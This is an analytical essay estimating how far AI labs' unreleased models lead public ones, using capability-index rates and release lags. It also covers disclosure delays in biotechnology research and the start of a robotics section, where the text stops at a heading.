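An outsider who thinks public information about AI is six months old still needs to know how much AI improves in six months. The calculation depends on the scale. On one that rises steadily, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has since 2024,

capability gap = rate of progress × lag.

At 15 points a year, a six-month lag hides 7.5 points. The time horizon grows by doubling instead. If it doubles every *d* months and the lag is *L* months,

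internal time horizon = public time horizon × 2^(*L*/*d*).

If horizons double every four months, a six-month delay is one and a half doublings. A company whose public model has a ten-hour horizon would have an in-house model with a horizon of about 28 hours.

The table uses lags of 2.5, six and nine months. Buck estimated that inside access is worth 2.5 months of foresight, and six and nine months are the middle and top of Kokotajlo's range of three to nine months.

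| Lag | Gap at 14 ECI points a year | Gap at 15 ECI points a year | Internal time horizon, doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 2.9 points | 3.1 points | 1.5 times the public one |
| 6 months | 7.0 points | 7.5 points | 2.8 times |
| 9 months | 10.5 points | 11.3 points | 4.8 times |

For comparison, the latest scores from Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 8.7 points above GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier.

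Both formulas set today's internal frontier equal to the public frontier *L* months from now. Estimating what companies have in-house is therefore the same problem as forecasting what the public will have later, and it can go wrong in the same ways.

Models also improve in jumps, so the first formula gives the average gap, not the gap on a particular day. A company might finish a model every four months, each 5 points better than the last, and release each one 2.5 months later. For 2.5 months out of every four, it would have an unreleased model 5 points ahead of its public one. For the other 1.5 months, its best model would be public and the gap would be zero. The average gap would be 3.1 points, as in the table.

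### Current rates of progress

Epoch AI most recently estimated, from data it accessed on 1 September 2026, that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. The rate for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis gave about 15 points a year after April 2024 and about 8 before. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gave 15.5 points a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 13 to 18.

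Using 15 points a year instead of 14 changes the six-month gap by only half a point. Using a rate from the wrong period matters much more. At 6 points a year, a six-month lag would mean a gap of only 3 points.

The rate also varies by ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well different curves predicted data the researchers had held back. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures.

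The four-month doubling time for time horizons comes from a rule of thumb that Naam describes. Among models METR has tested, the 80% time horizon doubled for about every five-point increase in ECI. At 15 points a year, it would double every four months, and at 14 points, every 4.3 months.

METR's own measurements suggest a slightly faster pace for the 50% horizon. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Lee (2026), gives horizons of 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon therefore grew 18-fold in 415 days, doubling about every 3.3 months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time could be anywhere from 2.1 to 4.7 months, even if the figure for o1 is exact. A six-month lag would then multiply the public horizon by as little as 2.4 or as much as 7.5. Four months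 is a reasonable round number for the doubling time, but nobody has measured it precisely.

ECI scores have a different problem. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, as Globaia notes, and this can change the gaps between models. GPT-5.5 Pro was 2.7 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro in an Epoch AI table from earlier in the year, but 7.1 points ahead in the September table. An outsider should therefore take both scores from the same edition and even then expect errors of a few points, which is about the size of the gain that a 2.5-month lag hides.

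### Checking the formula on a visible gap

Outsiders can test the first formula on open-weight models, because they can see the models on both sides of the gap. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. At 14 or 15 points a year, a four-month delay should give a gap of only about 5 points.

One pair of models shows how this can happen. Kimi K2.6 scores 151.0 in the September table. The first closed model to beat that score was Gemini 3 Pro, five months earlier. At 14 points a year, five months implies a gap of 5.8 points, but Kimi was 7.6 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, the best closed model when Kimi came out. Most of the difference arises because the formula starts counting from Kimi's score, while Gemini 3 Pro was already 2.1 points above it.

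A delay measured from the first better model therefore understates the gap if progress comes in large jumps. Lags for unreleased models mostly avoid this problem because they are measured from when the model itself exists. The example still shows that the formula can be off by two or three points even when both the lag and the scores are public.

### When the lag itself changes

The public trend equals the internal one only if the lag stays the same. Let *I*(*t*) be the capability of the internal frontier at time *t*, *P*(*t*) that of the public frontier, and *L*(*t*) the lag. Then

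*P*(*t*) = *I*(*t* − *L*(*t*)).

If the internal frontier rises at a steady rate *r*, the public frontier equals a constant plus *r* × (*t* − *L*(*t*)). Taking the derivative gives

public rate = *r* × (1 − d*L*/d*t*),

where d*L*/d*t* is how fast the lag is growing. If the lag grows by one month every four months, d*L*/d*t* is a quarter, and the public trend shows only three-quarters of the internal pace. An internal doubling time of four months would look like 5.3 months.

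If a company's internal models improve by 20 points a year while its lag grows from three months to six, the public sees only nine months of progress that year, or 15 points. An outsider who still assumes a three-month lag and uses the public rate will estimate a gap of 3.8 points at the end of the year. The true gap is 10 points. The estimate is too low because the outsider has underestimated both the lag and the rate of internal improvement.

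The effect is small when the lag changes slowly. If the lag grew by one month over the past year, a public rate of 14 points would mean an internal rate of about 15.3. The public trend alone can't show whether the lag is growing, since a steady lag with slower progress can produce the same line as a growing lag with faster progress. Only dated cases can distinguish the two, and there are very few.

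A shrinking lag does the opposite and makes progress look faster than it is. This could in principle explain part of the acceleration Epoch AI found in 2024. But to make a steady 8 points a year look like 15, the lag would have had to shrink by 10.5 months a year, or 21 months over two years, and the longest lag on record for an AI system was about ten months. If every company had been hiding ten months of progress in April 2024 and disclosed all of it within two years, the public record would have gained an extra 6.7 points. The faster rate actually added an extra 14 points over two years. Shrinking lags could therefore explain at most about half of the acceleration, and probably much less, because companies still hold models back.

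### When progress speeds up

The same lag means a larger gap between public and private capabilities when progress is faster. A six-month lag now means a gap of 7 points, compared with 3 at the old rate for non-reasoning models.

The latest public rate may still be too low, because the months that outsiders can't see are the most recent ones. Suppose progress was running at a rate *r* when the best public model first existed, and has been speeding up by *a* points a year each year since. If the lag *L* is in years,

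gap = *rL* + *aL*²/2.

If *r* is 15 points a year and *a* is 15, so that the rate of progress doubles over a year, a six-month lag hides 9.4 points of progress, compared with 7.5 at a constant rate. A nine-month lag hides 15.5 points, compared with 11.3. Acceleration matters more for long lags because its effect grows with the square of the delay.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Patel (2026) makes the same point about acceleration and also expects the lag to lengthen. Before a company can release a model, it has to build filters and product interfaces and make secure arrangements with cloud providers. It also has to train the model for work that doesn't help its own research, such as making PowerPoint slides. All this takes time that the company could spend on the next model. Patel also thinks new models may become unpopular once they start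 replacing office workers, which would give companies another reason to hold them back.

If progress became twice as fast and the lag twice as long, the gap would be four times as large. To prevent this, Patel proposes that no company should use a model to build its successor until that model has been publicly available for at least 90 days. A company could still keep a finished model secret, but it would have much less reason to, because the secret model couldn't speed up its research.

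### Adjusting the estimate

The formulas assume a hidden model is as good as the trend implies, but some finished models fall short. Epoch AI fits its trend only to models that set a record on release, so weaker models don't pull the line down. After Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, no model in the September table beat it, although the trend had reached 165 by late August. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and scored 161.6 and 161.1. An outsider who assumed in late August that the best public model was on the trend would have overestimated it by 2.5 points.

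A simple correction is to allow for the chance that the hidden model is no better than the public one. If the formula gives a gap of 7 points and the outsider puts that chance at one in four, the average estimate is about 5 points.

Insiders may also get more from the same model by using more computing power on each task. OpenAI sells Pro versions of its models that do more work on each answer, and their scores give some idea of the effect. The Pro version scored 1.8 points higher than the ordinary one for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. The 3.0-point lead equals about two and a half months of progress, though the uncertainty intervals overlap.

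Companies can give their models much more computing power on their own chips. On his blog, thezvi, Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's claim that companies use their AIs with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public does. The figure is offhand, and nobody has shown how many ECI points that much compute would add. Epoch AI's trend line already includes several Pro models, so adding three points for extra computing power would partly count the same advantage twice.

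The best model also differs by task. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, Claude Fable 5.2 beat the company's earlier Opus 5.5 by 69.9% to 62.3% on FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering benchmark. On AutomationBench, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4%. One company could have a large hidden lead in programming while another leads in automating office work. A single ECI gap averages these differences out, so it is a poor guide to any particular dangerous ability.

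A longer time horizon on benchmarks may not mean equally large gains at work. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. By contrast, Naam finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the ECI give horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

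Part of the difference arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the relevant field might finish up to ten times faster. The rest probably comes from vague instructions and other complications that benchmarks leave out. So a hidden model with 2.8 times the benchmark horizon of a public one is better, but it may not be able to handle real projects 2.8 times as long.

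### Giving a range

Most of the uncertainty in the gap comes from the lag. At 15 points a year, lags of 2.5 to nine months give gaps of 3.1 to 11.3 points. With a six-month lag, rates across Epoch AI's interval of 13 to 18 points a year give gaps of only 6.5 to 9 points. Better records of when models were finished would therefore improve the estimate more than better benchmarks would.

An outsider can estimate the internal frontier's score by adding the gap to the best public model's score. If that model has no score yet, the outsider can use the trend value instead. Epoch AI's trend value for 5 November 2026 is 167.7. Adding the gaps calculated at 14 points a year gives an estimate of about 171 to 178 for the internal frontier.

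The trend value is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a record-setting model on that date runs from 164.2 to 173.7. Combining the lowest trend value with the smallest gap, and the highest with the largest, would give a range of 167 to 184. That is wider than a 90% range should be, because the trend value and the gap are unlikely to both be at their extremes.

The lower half of the 3-to-11-point range seems more likely. At the current rate, the 105-day release lag for Claude Mythos Preview corresponds to a gap of 4 points. Outsiders would need evidence of a much longer lag, or of a recent acceleration, to justify an estimate near 11. They can't rule out a gap of zero on any given day, since a company may have just released its best model.

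### First test: Claude Mythos Preview

This test starts from METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. In March, METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it estimated at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

An outsider who assumed that horizons double every four months would have expected a model six weeks newer than Opus 4.6 to have a horizon of 12 × 2^(1.5/4), or about 16 hours. This matches METR's estimate almost exactly.

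But the test could hardly have failed. If Anthropic had made no progress, the prediction would have been 12 hours, which is also inside the interval. A doubling every two months would have given 20 hours, and a threefold jump 36. The starting value is just as uncertain. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." If the Opus 4.6 horizon was between 5 and 66 hours, the prediction for Mythos would range from 6.5 to 86 hours.

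The test can't rule out long lags either. A nine-month lag would put Anthropic's internal horizon at 57 hours if the starting point is 12 hours, just above the top of METR's interval. If the starting point is eight hours, the internal horizon would be 38 hours, well within the interval.

The ECI gives a more informative check. On 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, the company's best public model was Opus 4.6, which scored 155.0. A comparable model, Claude Fable 5, became public 105 days later and scored 162.5. The gap in February was therefore up to about 7.5 points, and probably smaller, because Fable 5 was newer than Mythos Preview. The formula gives 4.0 points, which could still be right, because the uncertainty intervals for the two scores also allow a gap as small as 2.8.

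If the formula's estimate was too low, a likely reason is that the formula describes a typical model and Mythos Preview was atypical. When a company says it is withholding a model because of the model's abilities, outsiders should expect a gap larger than rate times lag.

### Second test: Anthropic's unreleased models

METR's report of 5 November 2026 allows a better test, because an outsider could have made predictions the day before. By then, Anthropic had disclosed in its Claude Haiku 5.5 system card that its progress had become about 1.7 times as fast. For Mythos Preview, its disclosure lag had been 42 days and its release lag 105 days.

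If Anthropic's earlier pace was close to the industry's 14 points a year, 1.7 times that pace is about 24 points a year. A delay of 42 days at 14 points a year gives a low estimate of 1.6 points for the gap, and a delay of 105 days at 24 points a year gives a high estimate of 6.8 points.

| Question | Estimate from information public on 4 November | METR's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Which models were still unreleased? | Those finished since about 22 July | Three recent models, finished in July, August or September, and September or October |
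| How much faster was Anthropic's progress? | 1.7 times | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| How far ahead was the best unreleased model? | About 2 to 7 points | No comparable ECI score |
| How much longer was its time horizon? | 1.3 to 1.8 times the public one | No reliable measurement |

The dates fit well, but it was easy to predict that Anthropic had newer models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all released new flagships within two weeks of 4 November, and each had probably finished at least one by that date. The models' ages are more informative. A nine-month lag would have left models from as early as February unreleased. Apart from a model from 2022, the oldest unreleased model The Indian Express lists finished training in July, so it was at most about four months old. Its final release lag could still be long, because Anthropic may release it much later or never.

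The speed estimate was a little low but well within METR's interval. With an earlier pace of 14 points a year, the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 times that pace is about 3 points a year. This suggests that the unreleased models were better than an outsider would have expected from extending the public trend, though the 3 points don't measure the capability gap itself.

Both ratios describe only Anthropic. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's speed-up came from catching up with its competitors, and Epoch AI's scores support him. From Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's best public model improved at a rate of 23 points a year, compared with 17 for the industry's best model over almost the same period. An outsider who applied Anthropic's rate to every company would overestimate what the others had hidden.

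#### How large was the gap?

The size of the gap is the most important prediction and the hardest to check. Outsiders can estimate the unreleased models' scores from METR's chart, but they can't compare them directly with other companies' ECI scores because the chart uses Anthropic's scale. The chart does show that a model's age alone isn't enough to estimate its lead. At 14 to 24 points a year, Model 2's 97 or more days in-house would suggest a lead of roughly 4 to 6 points, but Model 2 scored nearly the same as a public model. The formula applies to a company's best unreleased model, and a company can keep a model unreleased long after building a better one.

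Anthropic's next release gives a rough measurement. It released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, five days after the cut-off, so the model almost certainly existed on 4 November. The two FrontierSWE scores can be converted into ECI points by rearranging the formula behind the index:

difference in capability = [ln(0.699/0.301) − ln(0.623/0.377)] / *a*.

The numerator is 0.34, and *a* is the benchmark's slope. With a steep slope of about 0.20, like ARC-AGI's, Fable 5.2 is 1.7 points ahead of Opus 5.5. With a shallow slope of about 0.08, like WeirdML's, it is 4.2 points ahead. The first result is just below the predicted range of 2 to 7, and the second is in the lower half of that range.

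This is only one benchmark, and Anthropic ran the tests itself. The company may also have had a better model in-house, which would make the real gap larger. Nobody outside Anthropic can be sure whether Fable 5.2 is one of the models METR described, because METR used codenames. If it is Model 3 or Model 4, Anthropic released it between 11 and 100 days after finishing its training.

Another public ranking can't settle the question. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 came first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, so part of the difference between that score and Opus 5.5's September score would come from the new method rather than the new model.

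The time-horizon formula remains untested on these models. Mythos Preview had already reached the limit of METR's tasks in March. An outsider could have predicted that Anthropic's unreleased models had horizons 1.3 or 1.8 times as long as its public ones, and no published measurement could have disproved either figure.

On the day METR's report came out, McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. If it includes exact scores and completion dates for Models 3 and 4, outsiders will be able to test the estimate properly by subtracting the score of Anthropic's best public model on 4 November and checking whether the gap was between 2 and 7 points.

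## Undisclosed progress in biotechnology

Biotechnology has no common scale like the Epoch Capabilities Index, so outsiders can't estimate laboratories' undisclosed progress by multiplying a lag by a rate of progress. The delays also have different causes. A biologist with a promising result usually has to show it works in cells or animals, wait for peer review, and perhaps file a patent application that stays confidential for 18 months. Occasionally somebody decides the result is too dangerous to publish.

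### Laboratory work

Within hours, an AI system can suggest a protein to study, but someone still has to test it. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most recent AI discoveries have come in fields where results can be checked fairly quickly, such as mathematics, and that checking is more complex and expensive in the life sciences.

A project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gives some idea of how long laboratory testing takes, even with robots. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making proteins without living cells, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston tested them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost of a test protein from $698 to $422 per gram. The six rounds took six months, although the robots could run hundreds of tests in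 parallel.

It's unclear how much of the cost saving came from GPT-5. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, reports that people chose the problem and set the limits of the search. The biggest improvement came in the third round, when the team gave the model internet access and data analysis tools but also improved two of the ingredients.

Six months is a short time in biotechnology, because a drug developer has to test a compound in animals and then in people, which usually takes years. But developers normally list human trials in public registers, so outsiders often know that a drug exists long before anyone, including its developer, knows whether it works.

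### Peer review and preprints

Peer review typically adds three or four months to the delay before publication. *Biomedical and life science articles by female researchers spend longer under review* (Alvarez-Ponce, Batz and Ramirez Torres, 2026) compared the submission and acceptance dates of almost 7.8 million articles. The median time under review was between 90 and 118 days, depending on the sex of the authors and their roles on the paper, and it changed little between 2003 and 2024. These figures count only time at the journal that accepted the paper, so an article first rejected elsewhere took longer to reach the public.

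Preprints let readers see work before a journal publishes it. *Tracking the popularity and outcomes of all bioRxiv preprints* examined papers posted up to November 2018 on bioRxiv, a large website for biology preprints. Among those that had reached a journal, the median time from preprint to journal publication was 166 days, and a tenth took more than 346 days. The true waits were probably longer, because the sample left out preprints that were still on their way to a journal (right truncation).

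*Phase 1 of the National Institutes of Health Preprint Pilot* reports an average wait of 100 days after the US programme's first year and 162 days after its second. The same bias may explain part of this rise, because a programme that is only a year old has had little chance to record long waits.

Many preprints take more than a year to reach a journal, and some never do. According to *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing*, journals published only 32% of preprints from 2019 within a year, and about 22% of those from 2020 to 2022. Someone who reads only journals will therefore miss most preprints for at least a year.

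Most biologists don't post preprints, though. *The rise of open data practices among bioscientists* sampled 555 bioscience papers published from the University of Edinburgh between 2014 and 2023, and found preprints for 22% of them and for 15% of those in biotechnology. If each preprint had saved readers 166 days, the average saving across all 555 papers would have been only 37 days. Preprints have probably become more common since 2014, but an outsider who follows them closely will still see many results only when a journal publishes them.

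### Patents

Patent applications are usually published after 18 months, but in the United States, inventors who don't seek patents abroad can keep an application confidential until the patent is granted.

Scientists often publish a paper well before their patent application becomes public, because they can publish safely once they have filed. Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues first filed for a patent on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 on 25 May 2012, and their paper came out 34 days later. Their international application became public on 28 November 2013, 17 months after the paper. Patent records are therefore most useful for finding work by companies that don't publish papers.

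These delays overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. Suppose a team gets its first result on 1 January 2027, spends six months confirming it, and files for a patent on 1 July. If it posts a preprint the same day, the disclosure lag is six months. If it goes straight to a journal that takes 166 days to publish the paper, the lag is about eleven and a half months. If it does neither, outsiders have to wait for the patent application to be published, and the lag is two years.

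### Results withheld as dangerous

In 2011, two teams had unpublished results on whether H5N1 bird flu could spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier, who led the team in Rotterdam, described his findings at a conference in September. In December, a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that could help someone repeat the work. The board changed its mind in March 2012, after both teams revised their papers. *Nature* published the other team's paper, by Yoshihiro Kawaoka and colleagues, in May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government made him get an export licence before sending the journal his final version.

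A Canadian team told a World Health Organization committee in November 2016 that it had synthesized horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. The company that paid for the work announced it in March 2017. Two journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* reviewed the risks and published it in January 2018, 14 months after the team told the committee.

A team led by Microsoft began studying another weakness in October 2023, testing whether the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders would recognise dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. The team warned suppliers before posting a preprint in December 2024, and published the full study in *Science* in October 2025. The main findings are public, but an independent biosecurity organisation controls access to the sensitive data, with stricter checks for the riskier material.

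| Work | First public news | Full paper | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fouchier's H5N1 study | September 2011 | June 2012 | 9 months |
| Horsepox synthesis | March 2017 | January 2018 | 10 months |
| AI-designed proteins and DNA screening | December 2024 | October 2025, with some data restricted | 10 months |

In all three cases, the full paper came out nine or ten months after the public learned roughly what the scientists had done. Some of that delay was ordinary peer review, so the safety decisions probably added about half a year. The disclosure lag before the first news is harder to measure, because the teams didn't say when they first had a result. For the Microsoft study, it was at most 14 months.

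The public knows about all three teams because they wanted to publish. If a scientist decides never to write up a dangerous result, there is no paper for a journal to delay, and outsiders may never learn of it.

### Biopreparat and He Jiankui

The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and founded Biopreparat the following year. Biopreparat was officially a civilian agency, and some of its institutes made ordinary medical products, but its main purpose was to develop biological weapons. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

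Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, which some respected American scientists found plausible. In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. By most accounts, he described a programme about ten times as large as Western intelligence had estimated. The West had taken 16 years to learn its scale, and the Russian government did not admit to the programme until 1992.

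American analysts had overestimated the Soviet missile force, but they underestimated the Soviet biological weapons program. A missile launcher is easy to recognize in a satellite photograph, while a factory that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like one that grows them for vaccines, and both need microbiologists, steel tanks and refrigerators. Analysts could see many of the buildings but didn't know what happened inside.

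A huge secret programme isn't necessarily ahead, however. Soviet molecular biology had fallen well behind the West by the early 1970s, and the Soviet Union founded Biopreparat partly to catch up. Outsiders mainly missed the scale and purpose of the Soviet work. Some of the weapons work may have gone beyond anything in the open literature, but there was no open Western programme to compare it with.

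A single laboratory can also surprise the public. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A few foreign scientists already knew. In April, seven months before the announcement, he had told one of them, the American Nobel laureate Craig Mello, about a pregnancy. He listed the trial in a Chinese register only in November, after the girls were born. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

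He Jiankui's techniques were not far ahead of published ones. In 2015, another Chinese team had reported editing human embryos that could not develop into babies. Other laboratories could probably have attempted what He did, but they chose not to because they considered it unsafe and unethical. The public misjudged what someone was willing to do, and an estimate of technical progress would not have corrected that mistake.

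### The disputed enzyme

Scientists can also keep a finding private for years just because they haven't finished writing it up. This may have happened to Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen.

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found an unusual enzyme next to a stretch of repeated DNA in viruses that infect bacteria. CRISPR also has repeated DNA, and Anthropic's chief executive suggested that the new system might be another way to edit genes. Within days, Mestre claimed that the finding matched his group's unpublished work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

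Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that his group identified the related RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same experimental data that Anthropic says Claude found on its own. If he is right, the finding existed for about four years before the public heard of it, longer than any of the deliberate delays in the table, even though nobody was trying to keep it secret.

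He had also uploaded drafts of his thesis to Claude. But Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that he told CNN he couldn't show Anthropic had taken his work. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists knew more in advance, and guided the search more closely, than the word "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists couldn't see them.

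Both sides could be telling the truth, since Mestre's work was unpublished. His dated drafts could show that his work came first, but finding out whether Claude had learned anything from him would require Anthropic's training records.

If Claude did find the system independently, scientists may find it harder to withhold discoveries of this kind. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) describes a search through 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. Scripps News reports that 950 AI agents took 21 hours to search the data and narrow about 3,500 candidates to 20. Any group with a strong model could run a similar search on a public database, so a pattern that one biologist has noticed there may not stay private for four years again. This doesn't apply to findings that depend on a laboratory's own experiments.

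The 21 hours did not include finding out what the enzyme does, and Anthropic's scientists still don't know the system's function after testing it in their laboratory. The work has not been peer reviewed. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results were interesting but didn't demonstrate gene editing. An outsider who counted the announcement as a new gene-editing tool would overestimate frontier capabilities.

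Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic had been running a biology laboratory since the spring but confirmed its existence only on 18 September.

### Can AI help beginners in a laboratory?

The best evidence on whether AI helps untrained people do biology comes from a trial that ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*) recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

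Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions and as many attempts as they liked, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without AI, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

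The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect, given how few people in either group completed the central tasks. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete them. The AI group got further before failing and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Results for biology tasks done on a computer look very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the contrast suggests that the ability to answer biology questions is a poor guide to the ability to do laboratory work. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show someone how to handle equipment.

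#### Why the trial's date matters

The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the trial ended, and by then the models were already old. Participants had GPT-5 for only the last 15 days and did most of the work with earlier models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. By June 2026 the public could use a model 12.5 points above GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

How much this matters depends on why the AI group failed. A better chatbot could help a lot if the main obstacle was bad advice, but not much if it was a lack of physical skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the mid-2025 models had often given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. Lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only barrier, and bad advice has since become less of one.

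This makes 1.4 a reasonable estimate for mid-2025 models and probably too low for current ones. The upper limit of 2.62 is also out of date. But better advice may not improve laboratory results by as much, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

Safety filters further complicate the comparison. The participants used models without them, but public models such as Claude Fable 5 have them, so a member of the public may get less help with dangerous work than a company's own staff or trusted partners.

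### Estimating what is possible now

A useful estimate starts by separating computer work from work that has to be done in a laboratory. The computer work, which includes searching databases, designing proteins, planning experiments and analysing results, can advance without outsiders noticing. It depends heavily on AI models, so the lags for AI are a sensible starting point, from about six weeks for Mythos to nine months at the top of Kokotajlo's range.

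Laboratory work limits how far an undisclosed project could have advanced. Suppose the best published enzyme has half the activity that a factory needs, and its makers finished their experiments ten months ago. If each round of testing takes a month, they have had time for about ten more. An average improvement of 3% per round would bring the enzyme to 67% of the target by now, and 7% would bring it to 98%. These figures are only a guide, because a much better design could still produce a large jump in one round.

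AI can shorten the process by choosing better experiments, so that fewer rounds are needed even if each experiment takes just as long. Current models aren't very good at this. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory decisions and asked what to do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. This is a company's own small benchmark, and a laboratory's choice isn't always the best one. But one-sentence hints helped, which suggests that the models often had the knowledge and failed to use it. Unreleased models might therefore improve quickly at choosing experiments.

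Physical work also leaves traces, such as equipment orders, job advertisements, new buildings, animal purchases and sometimes accidents. These are good evidence that somebody is working on biology, but it is hard to infer the work's purpose from them, as Biopreparat showed. A lack of traces is stronger evidence against a large effort than a small one, because a factory is hard to hide completely, while He Jiankui needed only a small team and the help of a few clinics.

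The ranges below are rough, and each is based on only a handful of cases.

| What is being estimated | Reasonable range for the delay | Main reason it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Biology skills of AI models on computers | 6 weeks to 9 months | Developers may block or withhold biological abilities for longer |
| Laboratory results from universities and companies | 6 months to 2 years | Some findings stay unpublished for much longer |
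| A small group doing what others refuse to do | Less than a year to several years | Technical progress doesn't show who is willing |
| A state weapons programme | No reliable upper limit | Civilian work can hide its purpose and size |

For ordinary biotechnology, a reasonable central guess is that results are disclosed a year after they are obtained. The lag could be six months if a team confirms its result quickly and posts a preprint, or two years if the patent application is the first public disclosure. Many of the undisclosed results will probably fail, because a design that looks excellent on a computer may do nothing in a cell.

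Weapons programmes need a different approach. It makes sense to assume that a capable state can do anything in the published literature, add a year or two of unpublished work, and accept that its programme could be ten times larger than it looks. Biopreparat's scale stayed hidden from Western governments for 16 years, but it spent much of that time catching up, so it would be absurd to credit every government with a 16-year scientific lead.

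## Undisclosed progress in robotics, and demonstrations that overstate it

Robotics companies publish videos much more readily than failure rates or training data. An outsider can therefore overestimate what a company's robots do in ordinary use while underestimating what the company has learned in private. A video shows that a robot did something once, but not how many attempts it took, whether a person was controlling the robot, or whether the robot could repeat it in another house.

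A robot that excels at one task may be poor at another. In August 2026, humanoid robots beat human records in the 100, 400 and 1,500 metres, according to Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026), but factories still had little use for them. Bill Ray, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says in TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* that people who watch a humanoid dance or run subconsciously assume it can also climb and throw.

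### What companies keep back

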